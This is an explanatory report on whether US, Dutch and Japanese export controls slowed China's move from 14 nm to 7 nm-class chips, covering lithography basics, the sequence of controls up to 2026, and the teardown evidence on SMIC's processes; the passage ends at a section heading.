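# Did semiconductor export controls cause or slow China's production of advanced chips?

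## Chip nodes, lithography and the sequence of export controls

Export controls are laws that forbid companies to sell listed goods abroad without a government licence. Since 2018 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used them to keep China from buying the most advanced semiconductors and many of the machines that make them. In that time Chinese factories went from the 14 nm generation of chips to the 7 nm generation and somewhat beyond. Analysts disagree about whether the controls slowed that progress, sped it up or made little difference. To follow the debate, a reader needs to know what a "7 nm" chip is, how a factory makes one and what each control blocked.

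### The companies

Few companies that design chips also manufacture them. Most send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms in factories called fabs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose customers include Apple and Nvidia. China's largest is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai.

Huawei, the Shenzhen maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs its own chips through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. Until 2020 TSMC made the best of them, and SMIC has since taken over that work. Two Chinese memory makers also turn up in the rules: CXMT, which makes DRAM (a computer's working memory), and YMTC, which makes NAND flash (its storage). The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print circuit patterns. It is the only maker of the most advanced type, as Lee (2026) notes in *Can China's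 chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

### What a node name means

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named after a length such as 28 nm, 14 nm or 7 nm. Until the 1990s, that length roughly matched a real feature of the chip, usually the transistor's gate. It then stopped matching, but foundries kept cutting the number by about 30 per cent per generation, because cutting both the length and width of a circuit by 30 per cent halves its area, and customers expected each new node to halve the area.

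No part of the wiring in a 7 nm chip is as small as 7 nm. In TSMC's first 7 nm process, the closest wires are 40 nm apart, measured from centre to centre, and neighbouring gates are more than 50 nm apart. Each company also chooses its own node numbers. Intel's 10 nm process fitted about 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with a little over 90 million for TSMC's 7 nm process. In 2021 Intel renamed a later version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7".

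Node names are therefore fairly useful for ranking one company's processes but poor for comparing companies. Transistor density is a better measure. Analysts give it in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) and calculate it from the size of standard circuit cells, though it leaves out speed, power use and the share of chips that work. SMIC named the processes that followed its 14 nm process N+1, N+2 and N+3, without a length, and outside analysts class the later ones as "7 nm-class". From here on, "advanced" means any process beyond 14 nm. US rules use different thresholds.

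### How a fab prints a layer, and where the light runs out

A chip is a stack of several dozen patterned layers, and the fab repeats much the same cycle for each. It coats the wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, with a light-sensitive film called resist. A machine called a scanner shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and a lens shrinks the image fourfold onto the film. A developer washes away the parts of the film that the light has changed. An etching tool then cuts into the uncovered areas, and the fab strips off the remaining resist before starting the next layer. Each new layer must align with the ones below to within a few nanometres, and engineers call any misalignment overlay error, or just overlay.

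The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The smallest printable half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ represents everything else in the process. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot physically be lower than 0.25. The deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners at issue use 193 nm light. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. An immersion scanner holds a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, so the formula gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. ASML rates its immersion machines at 38 nm. A single exposure therefore cannot print lines closer together than about 76 nm, but a 7 nm process needs some of them at 40 nm.

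Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography deals with this by reducing λ to 13.5 nm. ASML rates its standard EUV machines at a resolution of 13 nm, so they can print lines in one exposure that are too fine for a single DUV exposure. ASML has sold no EUV machine to China for advanced production.

### Multi-patterning and its costs

A fab without EUV can still make finer lines by building one layer in several passes. The usual method is self-aligned double patterning (SADP). The scanner first makes temporary ridges at a spacing it can print, say 80 nm. The fab covers them with a thin, even film, then etches straight down so the film survives only on the two side walls of each ridge. Dissolving the ridges leaves two thin walls for each one, 40 nm apart, which serve as the stencil for etching the layer underneath. Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process, using the first set of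 walls as the ridges for the second, and reduces the spacing to 20 nm.

Multiple patterning produces finer features but takes more machine time. The side-wall method yields only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces. If each layer needs three exposures instead of one, a scanner finishes a third as many layers in a day. The extra film and etch steps also occupy other tools and add to the weeks each wafer spends in the fab. A fab that cannot freely buy more scanners therefore has to give up some volume to make chips at finer nodes.

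Accuracy also suffers. The cuts must fall exactly between lines now only 40 nm apart, so overlay errors that would be harmless in a coarser process will cut the wrong wire. In the side-wall method, ridges a nanometre or two too wide also make the gaps alternate between too wide and too narrow across the whole wafer. For this reason, the economist Samirul Ariff Othman, whom Lee quotes, expects immersion DUV to produce more alignment errors, more defects and lower yields than EUV.

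Yield is the share of dies (the individual chips on a wafer) that work, and small losses at each step compound. In a hypothetical process where each critical step spoils one die in a hundred, 90 per cent of the dies survive ten steps and 67 per cent survive forty. Intel's 10 nm process, which used quadruple patterning and no EUV, reached volume production about three years late. Intel attributed the delay in large part to the number of patterning steps.

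Chipmakers can produce 7 nm chips without EUV. TSMC began volume production of its first 7 nm process in 2018 using only DUV, and Huawei's Kirin 980 phone processor was among the first chips made with it. TSMC introduced EUV in a later 7 nm variant in 2019, and only for a few layers. The industry therefore knew by 2018 that a competent fab with immersion DUV scanners could reach 7 nm. A Chinese 7 nm chip made the same way shows skill and persistence rather than a new physical method, and blocking EUV alone could not have prevented it.

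### The controls, 2018 to 2024

The earliest restriction came through diplomacy. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, US officials pressed the Dutch government to block the export, and the export licence lapsed in 2019. After that, the US restricted exports under its own law, mostly through two instruments.

The Entity List is a register of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, added Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates to the list, effective 16 May 2019. The licence requirement covered every item subject to US export rules. Chips that TSMC made in Taiwan were generally not subject to those rules, and HiSilicon kept ordering from TSMC for another year.

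The other instrument, the foreign direct product rule, closed that route. It extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, which in chipmaking means nearly everything, because every leading fab uses some American tools. The May 2020 version covered chipsets that a foreign foundry made to Huawei's or HiSilicon's specifications, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells in *BIS Expands Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule With Regard to Huawei*. Thompson Hine's client note, *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products*, gave 14 September 2020 as the last day for shipping certain items already in production. BIS revised the rule in August 2020, after which Huawei could not get around it by buying chips designed by other companies.

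SMIC's listing was narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the company on 18 December 2020 and published the notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020), four days later. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70+ entities to Entity List, including many in China*, licence officers were to presume denial only for items "uniquely required" for production at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and to judge everything else case by case. The word "uniquely" narrowed the rule, because an immersion scanner that can help make a 7 nm chip can also make a 28 nm one.

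On 7 October 2022 (WITA, *U.S. Export Controls Against China*, 2024), the United States moved from restricting listed companies to restricting China as a whole. The new controls covered AI chips, supercomputers and any item bound for advanced chip production in China (Converge Digest, *Summary of new US multilateral controls*). The thresholds for fabs were 16/14 nm for logic chips, 18 nm for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND flash (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). The controls therefore covered SMIC's existing 14 nm line, although this report does not count 14 nm as advanced.

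American rules did not fully bind Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, but their governments followed with controls of their own in 2023. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the Netherlands bars EUV exports and requires licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, while Japan controls 23 categories of equipment. Immersion machines differ mostly in overlay, on which multi-patterning depends. In October 2023 Washington covered less advanced machines than the Dutch had, claiming authority over scanners with an overlay between 1.5 and 2.4 nm bound for advanced Chinese fabs. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that the December 2024 update added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI processors need, and restricted more tools.

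| Date | Measure | What it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | US pressure on the Netherlands | Delivery of the EUV machine that SMIC had ordered, and all EUV sales to China since |
| 16 May 2019 | Huawei on the Entity List | Sales to Huawei of any item under US export rules, without a licence |
| 15 May 2020; revised August 2020 | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei | Chips made abroad for Huawei with US technology; ended TSMC's work for HiSilicon after 14 September 2020 |
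| 18 December 2020 | SMIC on the Entity List | Items uniquely required for 10 nm and below; other items case by case |
| 7 October 2022 | US country-wide rules | AI chips for China; tools, parts and the help of US persons for fabs at 16/14 nm logic, 18 nm DRAM or 128-layer NAND and beyond |
| July 2023 | Japanese rules | 23 categories of chipmaking equipment, without a licence |
| September 2023 | Dutch rules | The more advanced immersion DUV scanners (ASML's NXT:2000i and later), without a licence |
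| 17 October 2023 | US update | AI chips designed to slip under the 2022 limits; some older immersion scanners for advanced fabs |
| 2 December 2024 | US update | HBM; further types of chipmaking tool; about 140 more listed organisations |
| 19 November 2026 | US interim final rule | Foreign foundries' advanced chips for many Chinese designers; large-scale remote use of AI chips by Chinese companies |

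### The rule of November 2026 and TSMC's response

The newest entry in the table concerns Chinese designers more than Chinese fabs. Since January 2025, a US rule on foundries has treated an advanced logic chip as a restricted data-centre processor unless the foundry can show otherwise. A foundry could show this by measuring the design. TSMC used to check the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese chips, and could make those below the limits without an individual licence.

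The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed these options for designers that are not on a US list of approved or authorised firms. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), covered only the other half of the rule, on Chinese companies that rent AI chips in foreign data centres. That half requires a licence above 12 million units of total processing performance at one site or across linked sites, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors.

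Within a day or so, TSMC called a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Affected designers may generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes if the chip has no HBM and needs no advanced packaging. TSMC is also to check customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries elsewhere. Publicly, it said only that it would comply with the rules as applicable. The approved list names Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese firms, but no company from mainland China.

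Another source told Reuters that some Chinese designers of AI chips had been using TSMC's 7 nm process up to 19 November, under arrangements that Reuters could not verify. If so, the 2020 rule cut off Huawei but not China as a whole, and part of China's supply of advanced chips came from TSMC rather than Chinese production. The new rule does not change SMIC's equipment, but it may bring SMIC more customers, much as the 2020 rule brought it Huawei. It is too recent to have affected anything measured so far.

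### Pending legislation on DUV machines and servicing

The remaining argument is about immersion DUV, because many Chinese fabs can still receive older machines and ASML still services the ones already there. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, introduced on 2 April 2026, would end both. It would cover all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay", with an exception for existing foreign-owned fabs. It would also impose a policy of denial on servicing at covered Chinese facilities, including remote diagnosis, software updates and training. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before the United States extended its own jurisdiction to their companies' exports.

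The bill's sponsor offered a softer version later in April. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies 240 days and calls for a presumption of denial on exports to key fabs instead of the original's flat denial. Servicing would still need a licence.

The Dutch government has called the bill's reach into other countries' exports unacceptable. China accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and ASML's finance chief expects a full servicing ban to cost the company 14 to 15 per cent of revenue. A ban on new sales alone might come late, since IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A servicing ban could have an effect sooner, as IO+ puts the time before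 yields degrade without ASML's maintenance at 12 to 18 months. That range is best read as an informed guess, because IO+ does not explain its basis and no Chinese fab has yet gone through such a cut-off. The Dutch also fear that a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking. Chinese firms have reportedly begun mass production of a domestic immersion scanner, Lee writes, though it is not yet clear whether they can make it reliably and at competitive yields.

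On 8 December 2026, a version of the MATCH Act appeared in the text of the annual US defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote former White House official Chris McGuire, who considers this version weaker than the original but says it would stop foreign suppliers from using American technology in some important advanced tools that they are still allowed to sell to China. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

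### Which controls, and slowed in what sense

"The controls" can refer to any of several measures, and whether they slowed China may have a different answer for each. The EUV block came first and mainly affects the nodes where DUV becomes impractical. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, it should "in principle" prevent production at 3 nm and 2 nm. At 7 nm it could only make production slower and more expensive.

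The two company listings may even have had opposite effects on China's production of advanced chips. Restrictions on SMIC made tools harder to get, while the rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC gave SMIC a large, technically demanding customer with no other supplier. SMIC had already made its first 7 nm-class chips by October 2022, so the rules issued that month cannot have delayed that step, though they may have affected later processes and the building of new fabs.

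"Slowed" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to the date a node arrives, the quality of production or the output. The date shifts by a year or more depending on whether one counts risk production (trial runs on a process still being tuned) or volume production (steady manufacture for sale). Quality covers the chips' density, speed and power use, as well as the fab's yield. Output is the number of working chips made in a year. A fab using multi-patterning can easily reach a node on schedule but make few good chips, at high cost. A control that deprived SMIC of scanners could halve its output without delaying its 7 nm process.

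The effect of each control is the difference between China's actual production of advanced chips and what it would have been without that control. SMIC's lag behind TSMC is not enough to show this effect, because SMIC was already years behind before any of the controls began.

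## When Chinese fabs first made 7 nm chips and how the dates are known

SMIC made its first 7 nm chip without announcing it, and outsiders learned of it in July 2022, after a Canadian laboratory took apart a Bitcoin-mining machine. They have pieced together the earlier history from a customer's website, a leaked resignation letter and guarded statements in SMIC's annual reports. SMIC's first 7 nm-class chips date from between late 2020 and the summer of 2021, depending on the source and on what counts as production. The first chip to show a complete process came about two years later. The dates matter because SMIC went on the Entity List in December 2020, and a control cannot have delayed work it had already finished.

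### What a teardown can and cannot establish

Most of the public evidence about SMIC comes from teardowns by one laboratory, TechInsights in Ottawa. In a teardown, the laboratory buys a product, removes the chips and works out how they were made.

Analysts first read the markings on the package, the casing that protects the chip. These usually include a part number and a code for the week of packaging. The analysts then remove the package and photograph the die. The photographs show its size, the arrangement of its blocks (processor cores, graphics, memory) and often small marks that the designer left in the layers. To identify the manufacturing process, they cut through the die and image the exposed edge with an electron microscope. They measure the spacings that define a node: from one transistor gate to the next, from one fin (a thin upright ridge of silicon that the gate wraps around)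 to the next, and from one wire to the next in the lowest metal layers. They compare the results with those from chips whose maker and process they already know.

A laboratory can identify a chip's process more easily when it has an earlier chip from the same process for comparison. TechInsights, quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Kirin 9020 continues to use SMIC 7nm process*, assigned Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 2024 phone processor, to SMIC's N+2 process because it had the same minimum features, metal layer stack and critical dimensions as an earlier N+2 chip. For the first chip from a new process, analysts have to reason from the foundry's older chips and from other companies' versions of the node.

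Microscope analysis reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, written for TechInsights, that it cannot identify the machines that made them. The title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* therefore claims more than the method can show. It is also misleading, since SMIC lacked EUV machines but had plenty of other Western equipment. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) write in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that they had heard SMIC had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners from ASML.

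A teardown also gives only a latest possible date for when the process first existed. If a laboratory has the chip in June, the process existed some months earlier, because a 7 nm wafer spends roughly two to three months in the fab and the chips then need packaging and assembly. A week code on the package narrows down when that chip was made, but neither the code nor the die shows when the fab made its first chip of that kind or how many it has made since.

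Yield is harder still, since the dies that failed never reach a shop. Patel and colleagues tried to judge the yield of SMIC's N+2 process from indirect signs. Their sources in China put the defect density at about 0.14 (by convention, defects per square centimetre), the structures in TechInsights' images looked clean and uniform, and phones with the chip varied little in speed. Other commentators claimed that only 10 per cent of the dies worked. The usual simple formula is

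yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the die's area and D the defect density. For a die of 107 mm², a density of 0.14 gives a yield of about 86 per cent, while a yield of 10 per cent would need a density above 2. The two camps thus differed about fifteenfold over the same chip. The clean images count somewhat against the pessimists, but the formula leaves out dies that work and are too slow or power-hungry to sell, and Patel and colleagues had no figure for those.

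### The MinerVa Bitcoin miner

On 19 July 2022, TechInsights posted a short notice titled *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. MinerVa Semiconductor is a Chinese company that sells Bitcoin mining machines, and TechInsights had bought its chip on the open market. TechInsights wrote in the notice that SMIC "appears to have used" 7 nm technology. After comparing the chip with TSMC's 7 nm process, TechInsights stated without qualification that SMIC had used 7 nm technology and reported many similarities between the two.

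The laboratory probably had the chip some weeks before it published. Its detailed reports on the miner carry the numbers 2205 and 2206. These digits seem to stand for year and month, since its report on a Huawei chip released in late summer 2023 carries the number 2309. If so, the physical evidence dates from May or June 2022.

Many accounts put the start of production a year earlier, in July 2021, and attribute the date to TechInsights, but it comes from MinerVa, the customer. Manners (2022), in *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs*, credited TechInsights with finding that SMIC had been shipping the chip for a year, and 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* did much the same. TechInsights' public notices on the miner give no start date, and the laboratory could not have determined one by examining the chip under a microscope. SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping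 7nm Foundry ASICs*, published the day after the TechInsights notice, attributes the date to MinerVa. Bloomberg's *China’s Top Chipmaker Makes Big Tech Advances Despite US Curbs* (2022) reports that MinerVa's website gave July 2021 as the start of mass production without naming the manufacturer.

It is unclear how far to trust the website. MinerVa had machines to sell and a reason to make its chip look available. It also did not define mass production, and a customer that receives saleable chips from a foundry's trial runs could use the phrase in good faith. However, SemiAnalysis reports that MinerVa added the product to its site on 22 September 2021. If the company added the July date at the same time, it did so ten months before TechInsights linked the chip to SMIC, and so did not invent the date in response to that news. A person familiar with the matter confirmed the TechInsights finding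 to Bloomberg, though apparently not the date.

Reports from the time do not settle whether SMIC first shipped 7 nm chips in July 2021. That month, Caixin Global's *Key Researcher Leaves Chinese Mainland's Leading Chipmaker* (2021) described SMIC as still spending money to get 7 nm into mass production. This is only weak evidence against the July date, because a journalist could easily have missed one small customer's order. SMIC's results for the last quarter of 2021 still gave its range as 0.35 micron to 14 nm, but this is even weaker evidence. The company was by then on the Entity List, and SemiAnalysis suspects that it kept quiet for fear of the reaction in Washington. July 2021 is a plausible date for the first shipments, but mid-2022 is the earliest that anyone outside the companies can prove.

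### Why a mining chip was weak evidence

Even a proven 7 nm miner did not show that SMIC could make a 7 nm phone or AI processor, partly because the miner's die was so small. The MinerVa die measures 4.6 by 4.2 mm, or about 19 mm². If a new process leaves one defect in every square centimetre, then by the formula above 82 per cent of dies that small would work, against 34 per cent of dies the size of a phone processor. SMIC could therefore have easily supplied MinerVa using a process with far too many defects for Huawei's purposes.

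Poor chips also matter less in a mining machine than in a phone. The machine has three boards of 120 chips each, and every chip repeats the same simple calculation, so one slow chip out of 360 barely reduces the total output. A phone has a single main processor, and all of it must work.

The more technical objection is that a miner needs very little memory. Most processors carry fast memory on the die, called SRAM, built from millions of identical bit cells. Designers pack these cells more tightly than almost anything else on the chip, so they are a severe test of a new process, and the industry expects a full 7 nm process to shrink both the logic and the bit cells. TechInsights wrote in 2022, in a passage that 3DTested quotes, that the chip "likely demonstrates the logic part but not the bitcell aspect". It called the miner a low-volume product and a possible stepping stone to a true 7 nm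 process.

Some in the trade doubted that even the chip's logic circuitry was 7 nm. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, pointed out that engineers had generally placed SMIC's next process closer to 10 nm, and that TechInsights' technical note gave no wire spacing or transistor structure that a reader could check. TechInsights' later comparison includes measurements that answer this doubt, but only subscribers can see them. Everyone else had to trust TechInsights until a bigger chip appeared. Clarke also noted that specialists had expected the process for two years, because SMIC and its partners had been talking about it since early 2020.

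### What SMIC and its partners said in 2020

In February 2020 SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, told an earnings meeting that the company's N+1 process was very close to 7 nm in power use and stability. CnTechPost's *SMIC achieves breakthrough in 7nm process* (2020) reports that Liang said N+1 performed 20 per cent better than SMIC's 14 nm process and used 57 per cent less power. A 7 nm process would normally perform 35 per cent better, so N+1 was less close in speed, and Liang recommended it for low-power products. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese SMIC Tapes Out First N+1 ‘7 nm’ Chip* reports that SMIC put N+1's density at up to 2.7 times that of 14 nm, though not for every kind of structure.

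On 18 September 2020 SMIC said it was introducing N+1 to customers and expected small trial batches by the end of the year. The next month Innosilicon (2020), a Chinese chip-design company, announced the first successful tape-out on N+1. In a tape-out, a designer sends a finished layout to the fab for masks and samples. Innosilicon reported that the samples passed all their function tests, after months of repeated trials to help SMIC raise its yield. The announcement is good evidence that N+1 silicon existed by October 2020, but Innosilicon did not say whether it was a commercial product or a test chip. Steady output usually comes months or years after working samples, according to a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom CnTechPost quotes at second hand.

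### Liang's letter of December 2020

The fullest inside account is Liang's letter to SMIC's board for its meeting of 15 December 2020. Liang had run process development at TSMC and then helped Samsung jump from 28 nm to 14 nm before joining SMIC in 2017. Six days before the meeting, Liang had learned by telephone that the board was about to appoint Chiang Shang-yi, a former superior of Liang's at TSMC, as vice-chairman. Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted* includes a complete English translation of the letter.

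Liang's letter first describes US pressure on SMIC as a serious threat to the company's advanced technology. Liang wrote that in three years, more than 2,000 engineers under Liang's direction had completed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, which would take an ordinary company over ten years. Liang had hardly taken a day off, even during a life-threatening episode in June 2019. According to the letter, SMIC had 28 nm, 14 nm, 12 nm and N+1 in volume production and had finished developing 7 nm, which could enter risk production the following April. Work had begun on the eight most critical and difficult technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm, but full development would start only when an EUV machine arrived. Liang no longer felt respected or trusted and would resign once the board and shareholders had approved the appointment. Liang also wanted a fair assessment of the three years,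 with a right of appeal, and asked the secretary to enter the statement in the minutes.

English accounts often misstate SMIC's progress on 5 nm and 3 nm. Zafar's article says that SMIC had completed the eight technologies for these nodes, but the Chinese text, as reproduced by the Hong Kong broker uSMART, says only that SMIC had started on them in an orderly way.

In its public replies, reproduced in 半导体行业观察's *内斗再上演*, SMIC did not confirm that the text was authentic. It said that it was aware of Liang's conditional wish to resign and was checking Liang's real intentions. According to uSMART, a person close to the company told reporters that Liang had handed in a resignation and that the account of the five generations was accurate. Liang ultimately stayed. On this evidence, the letter is probably genuine, but nobody has proved that Liang wrote every word.

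Liang was arguing for the value of the work, which is a reason to discount his claims. But he was writing to SMIC's own directors, who could easily check them, and not to investors or the press. He also admitted a failure to get further without EUV, which he would have left out if he were boasting. He wrote the letter three days before SMIC's addition to the Entity List took effect. If he was right, SMIC had finished developing 7 nm before the listing, although some American suppliers had needed licences to ship to it since the autumn.

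### The annual reports and the naming problem

SMIC's annual reports are less explicit than Liang was. The *2019 Annual Report* confirms that 14 nm was in mass production and brought in about 1 per cent of wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2019. The *Annual Report 2020*, dated 31 March 2021, says that a "second generation" of FinFET technology (transistors with fins), much denser than the 14 nm first generation, had entered risk production, but does not call it N+1 or 7 nm. It was the first SMIC process to use quadruple patterning to form the fins.

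The same report uses "mass production" only for a process that has met the required standard for yield and other delivery targets. By that definition, the new process was not yet in mass production at the end of March 2021.

SMIC had also finished a low-voltage version of the second-generation process, for circuits running at 0.33 to 0.35 volts. Bitcoin miners are among the very few products that run at such low voltages, because electricity is their main running cost. The low-voltage version therefore fits a first customer like MinerVa rather well, though this is an inference, since the report does not mention mining.

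The sources use different names for SMIC's processes. In his letter, Liang treats N+1 and 7 nm as separate technologies, with N+1 already in volume production and 7 nm four months from trial runs. TechInsights called the process in the MinerVa chip "N+1 7nm", while SemiAnalysis called it N+2. The "second generation" in the annual report could be either N+1 or Liang's 7 nm. Zafar, in *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest*, sets that passage beside Liang's promise of 7 nm risk production in 2021, which would make the second generation Liang's 7 nm. The previous year's report is evidence against this, because according to it customers were already engaged with the second generation in March 2020, and N+1 was the process that SMIC was introducing to customers that year.

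The most likely explanation is that SMIC and TechInsights used different criteria for 7 nm. SMIC did not count N+1 as 7 nm internally because it was too slow. TechInsights went by dimensions, which were small enough for it to classify N+1 as a first-generation 7 nm process and N+2 as the second generation. If that is right, "7 nm" in Liang's letter refers to N+2.

The date of the first Chinese 7 nm chip depends on which process made the miner. If it was N+1, SMIC was making what outsiders call 7 nm chips by the end of 2020, and July 2021 is only when one customer's production began. If it was N+2, trial runs in April 2021 would have delivered their first wafers at about the time MinerVa gives. N+1 is more likely, because TechInsights measured the chip and SemiAnalysis gave no reason for its label. The letter and the annual report would then still conflict on how far N+1 had progressed. SMIC's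 directors accept legal responsibility for the report, so risk production by 31 March 2021 is the safer claim, although a newly sanctioned company may have had some reason to understate its progress.

### The Kirin 9000S, August 2023

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023 with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. It was natural to suspect that the chip was old stock, because TSMC had made the earlier Kirin 9000 on its 5 nm process until the September 2020 cut-off, and the two chips looked alike from outside. The new die is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, which TechInsights' study of the die's layout describes as similar to the marks in phones from 2020 and 2021. The new die measures 107 mm², compared with 105 mm² for the old one.

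TechInsights found that the chip's critical dimensions were smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and larger than those of any 5 nm process it had seen. This ruled out leftover Kirin 9000 chips, which TSMC had made at 5 nm. The spacing of the gates, fins and lowest wires put the chip at 7 nm, and TechInsights identified SMIC as the maker from various features of the die, which its public notice does not list. Yole Group's *Technology, Process and Cost* study also confirmed that the chip's fabrication differed from the Kirin 9000's, but Yole wrote that it "assumed" SMIC's N+2 process. The attribution to SMIC therefore rests mainly on TechInsights' analysis.

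The objections to the miner do not apply to this chip, which is more than five times as large and combines processor cores, graphics and a 5G modem. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* calls it the first Chinese-made chip the laboratory had found at this level that supports all the elements of a full processor, including SRAM bit cells. The phone containing it was on public sale in China, and the Taipei Times (2024), carrying a Bloomberg report, says that consumers rushed to buy it in the last quarter of the year. Those sales are the evidence of volume production, because the die would look the same if SMIC had made only a thousand. Given the time needed for fabrication, packaging and assembly, SMIC must have been running N+2 wafers for Huawei by about the spring of 2023.

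### The Kirin 9006C, a false alarm

In December 2023, Huawei began selling a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a processor called the Kirin 9006C. Huawei's website listed it as a 5 nm chip, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei* report. TSMC could no longer supply Huawei, and SMIC's 7 nm chip had surprised observers a few months earlier. Some industry experts applied the same reasoning as before, but without microscope evidence, and wrongly concluded that SMIC had now reached 5 nm.

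TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* notice reports that the die inside the laptop has the same stack of metal layers and process as the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, and that its package dates from week 35 of 2020. The package bears the code "2035-CN", which 3DTested's *Huawei's 5nm Kirin 9006C laptop chip was reportedly produced by TSMC* explains as the week of 24 to 30 August 2020, with packaging probably in China. TSMC lost the right to supply Huawei about two weeks later. The most natural explanation is that the chip came from the stock that Huawei built up in 2019 and 2020, though it is odd that Huawei left such expensive chips unused for three years.

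Huawei's website was accurate, since the chip was 5 nm. People mistook the product's launch date for the processor's production date. For any Huawei product launched after 2020, a node name in the specifications is therefore not evidence that the chip was made in China until someone has opened the chip's package to check.

### The dates from 14 nm to the Kirin 9050 Pro

TechInsights found SMIC's N+3 process in a later chip, the Kirin 9030 from the Mate 80 Pro Max phone, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*. TechNode reports that Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026 and says the chip gains density by stacking two layers of circuitry.

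In the table, the last column lists only the controls added since the row above. All the earlier ones remained in force.

| Chip or process | Earliest claim | Earliest physical proof | Strength of evidence | Controls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC 14 nm | Mass production in late 2019 (SMIC) | SMIC 14 nm chips that TechInsights examined before the miner (Abt) | Strong: reported sales as well as chips | Block on EUV; Huawei on the Entity List |
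| N+1, working samples | October 2020 (Innosilicon) | None from that year | Fair: a partner's announcement, in line with SMIC's own statements | Foreign direct product rule for Huawei; licences for some US supplies to SMIC |
| N+1, volume production | December 2020 (Liang's letter) | The MinerVa chip, mid-2022, if TechInsights' label is right | Weak for the date: SMIC's report of March 2021 mentions only risk production | None; SMIC's listing followed three days later |
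| "7 nm" (probably N+2), risk production | Due in April 2021 (Liang's letter) | None from that year | Fair: a forecast by the executive in charge | SMIC on the Entity List |
| MinerVa miner chip | July 2021 (MinerVa's website) | July 2022, perhaps May (TechInsights) | Strong for a 7 nm-class chip, fair for the start date, weak for a complete process | None |
| N+2, Kirin 9000S | August 2023 (phone on sale) | September 2023 (TechInsights) | Strong for the process; sales show volume production | US country-wide rules of October 2022; Japanese rules |
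| Supposed SMIC 5 nm, Kirin 9006C | December 2023 (press speculation) | None: TSMC made the chip in 2020 (TechInsights) | Refuted | Dutch rules; US update of October 2023 |
| N+3, Kirin 9030 | Late 2025 (phone on sale) | Teardown of the Mate 80 Pro Max (Wccftech) | Strong for the process | US update of December 2024; foundry rule of January 2025 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro | September 2026 (Huawei's launch) | The phone, on sale from 12 September 2026 (TechNode) | Strong that the chip exists; Huawei's launch figures do not identify its process | None |

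## The case that controls slowed China

Analysts who think the controls slowed China accept that SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm-class chips as the restrictions tightened. They think this proves little, because a company with new fabs, experienced engineers and state money would normally make better chips each year anyway. They would instead compare SMIC's progress with what it would have achieved if it could have bought any machine it could afford, above all an EUV scanner. Nobody can observe that outcome, so they have to estimate it, starting from a real order for one machine.

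### The EUV order and the Dutch licence

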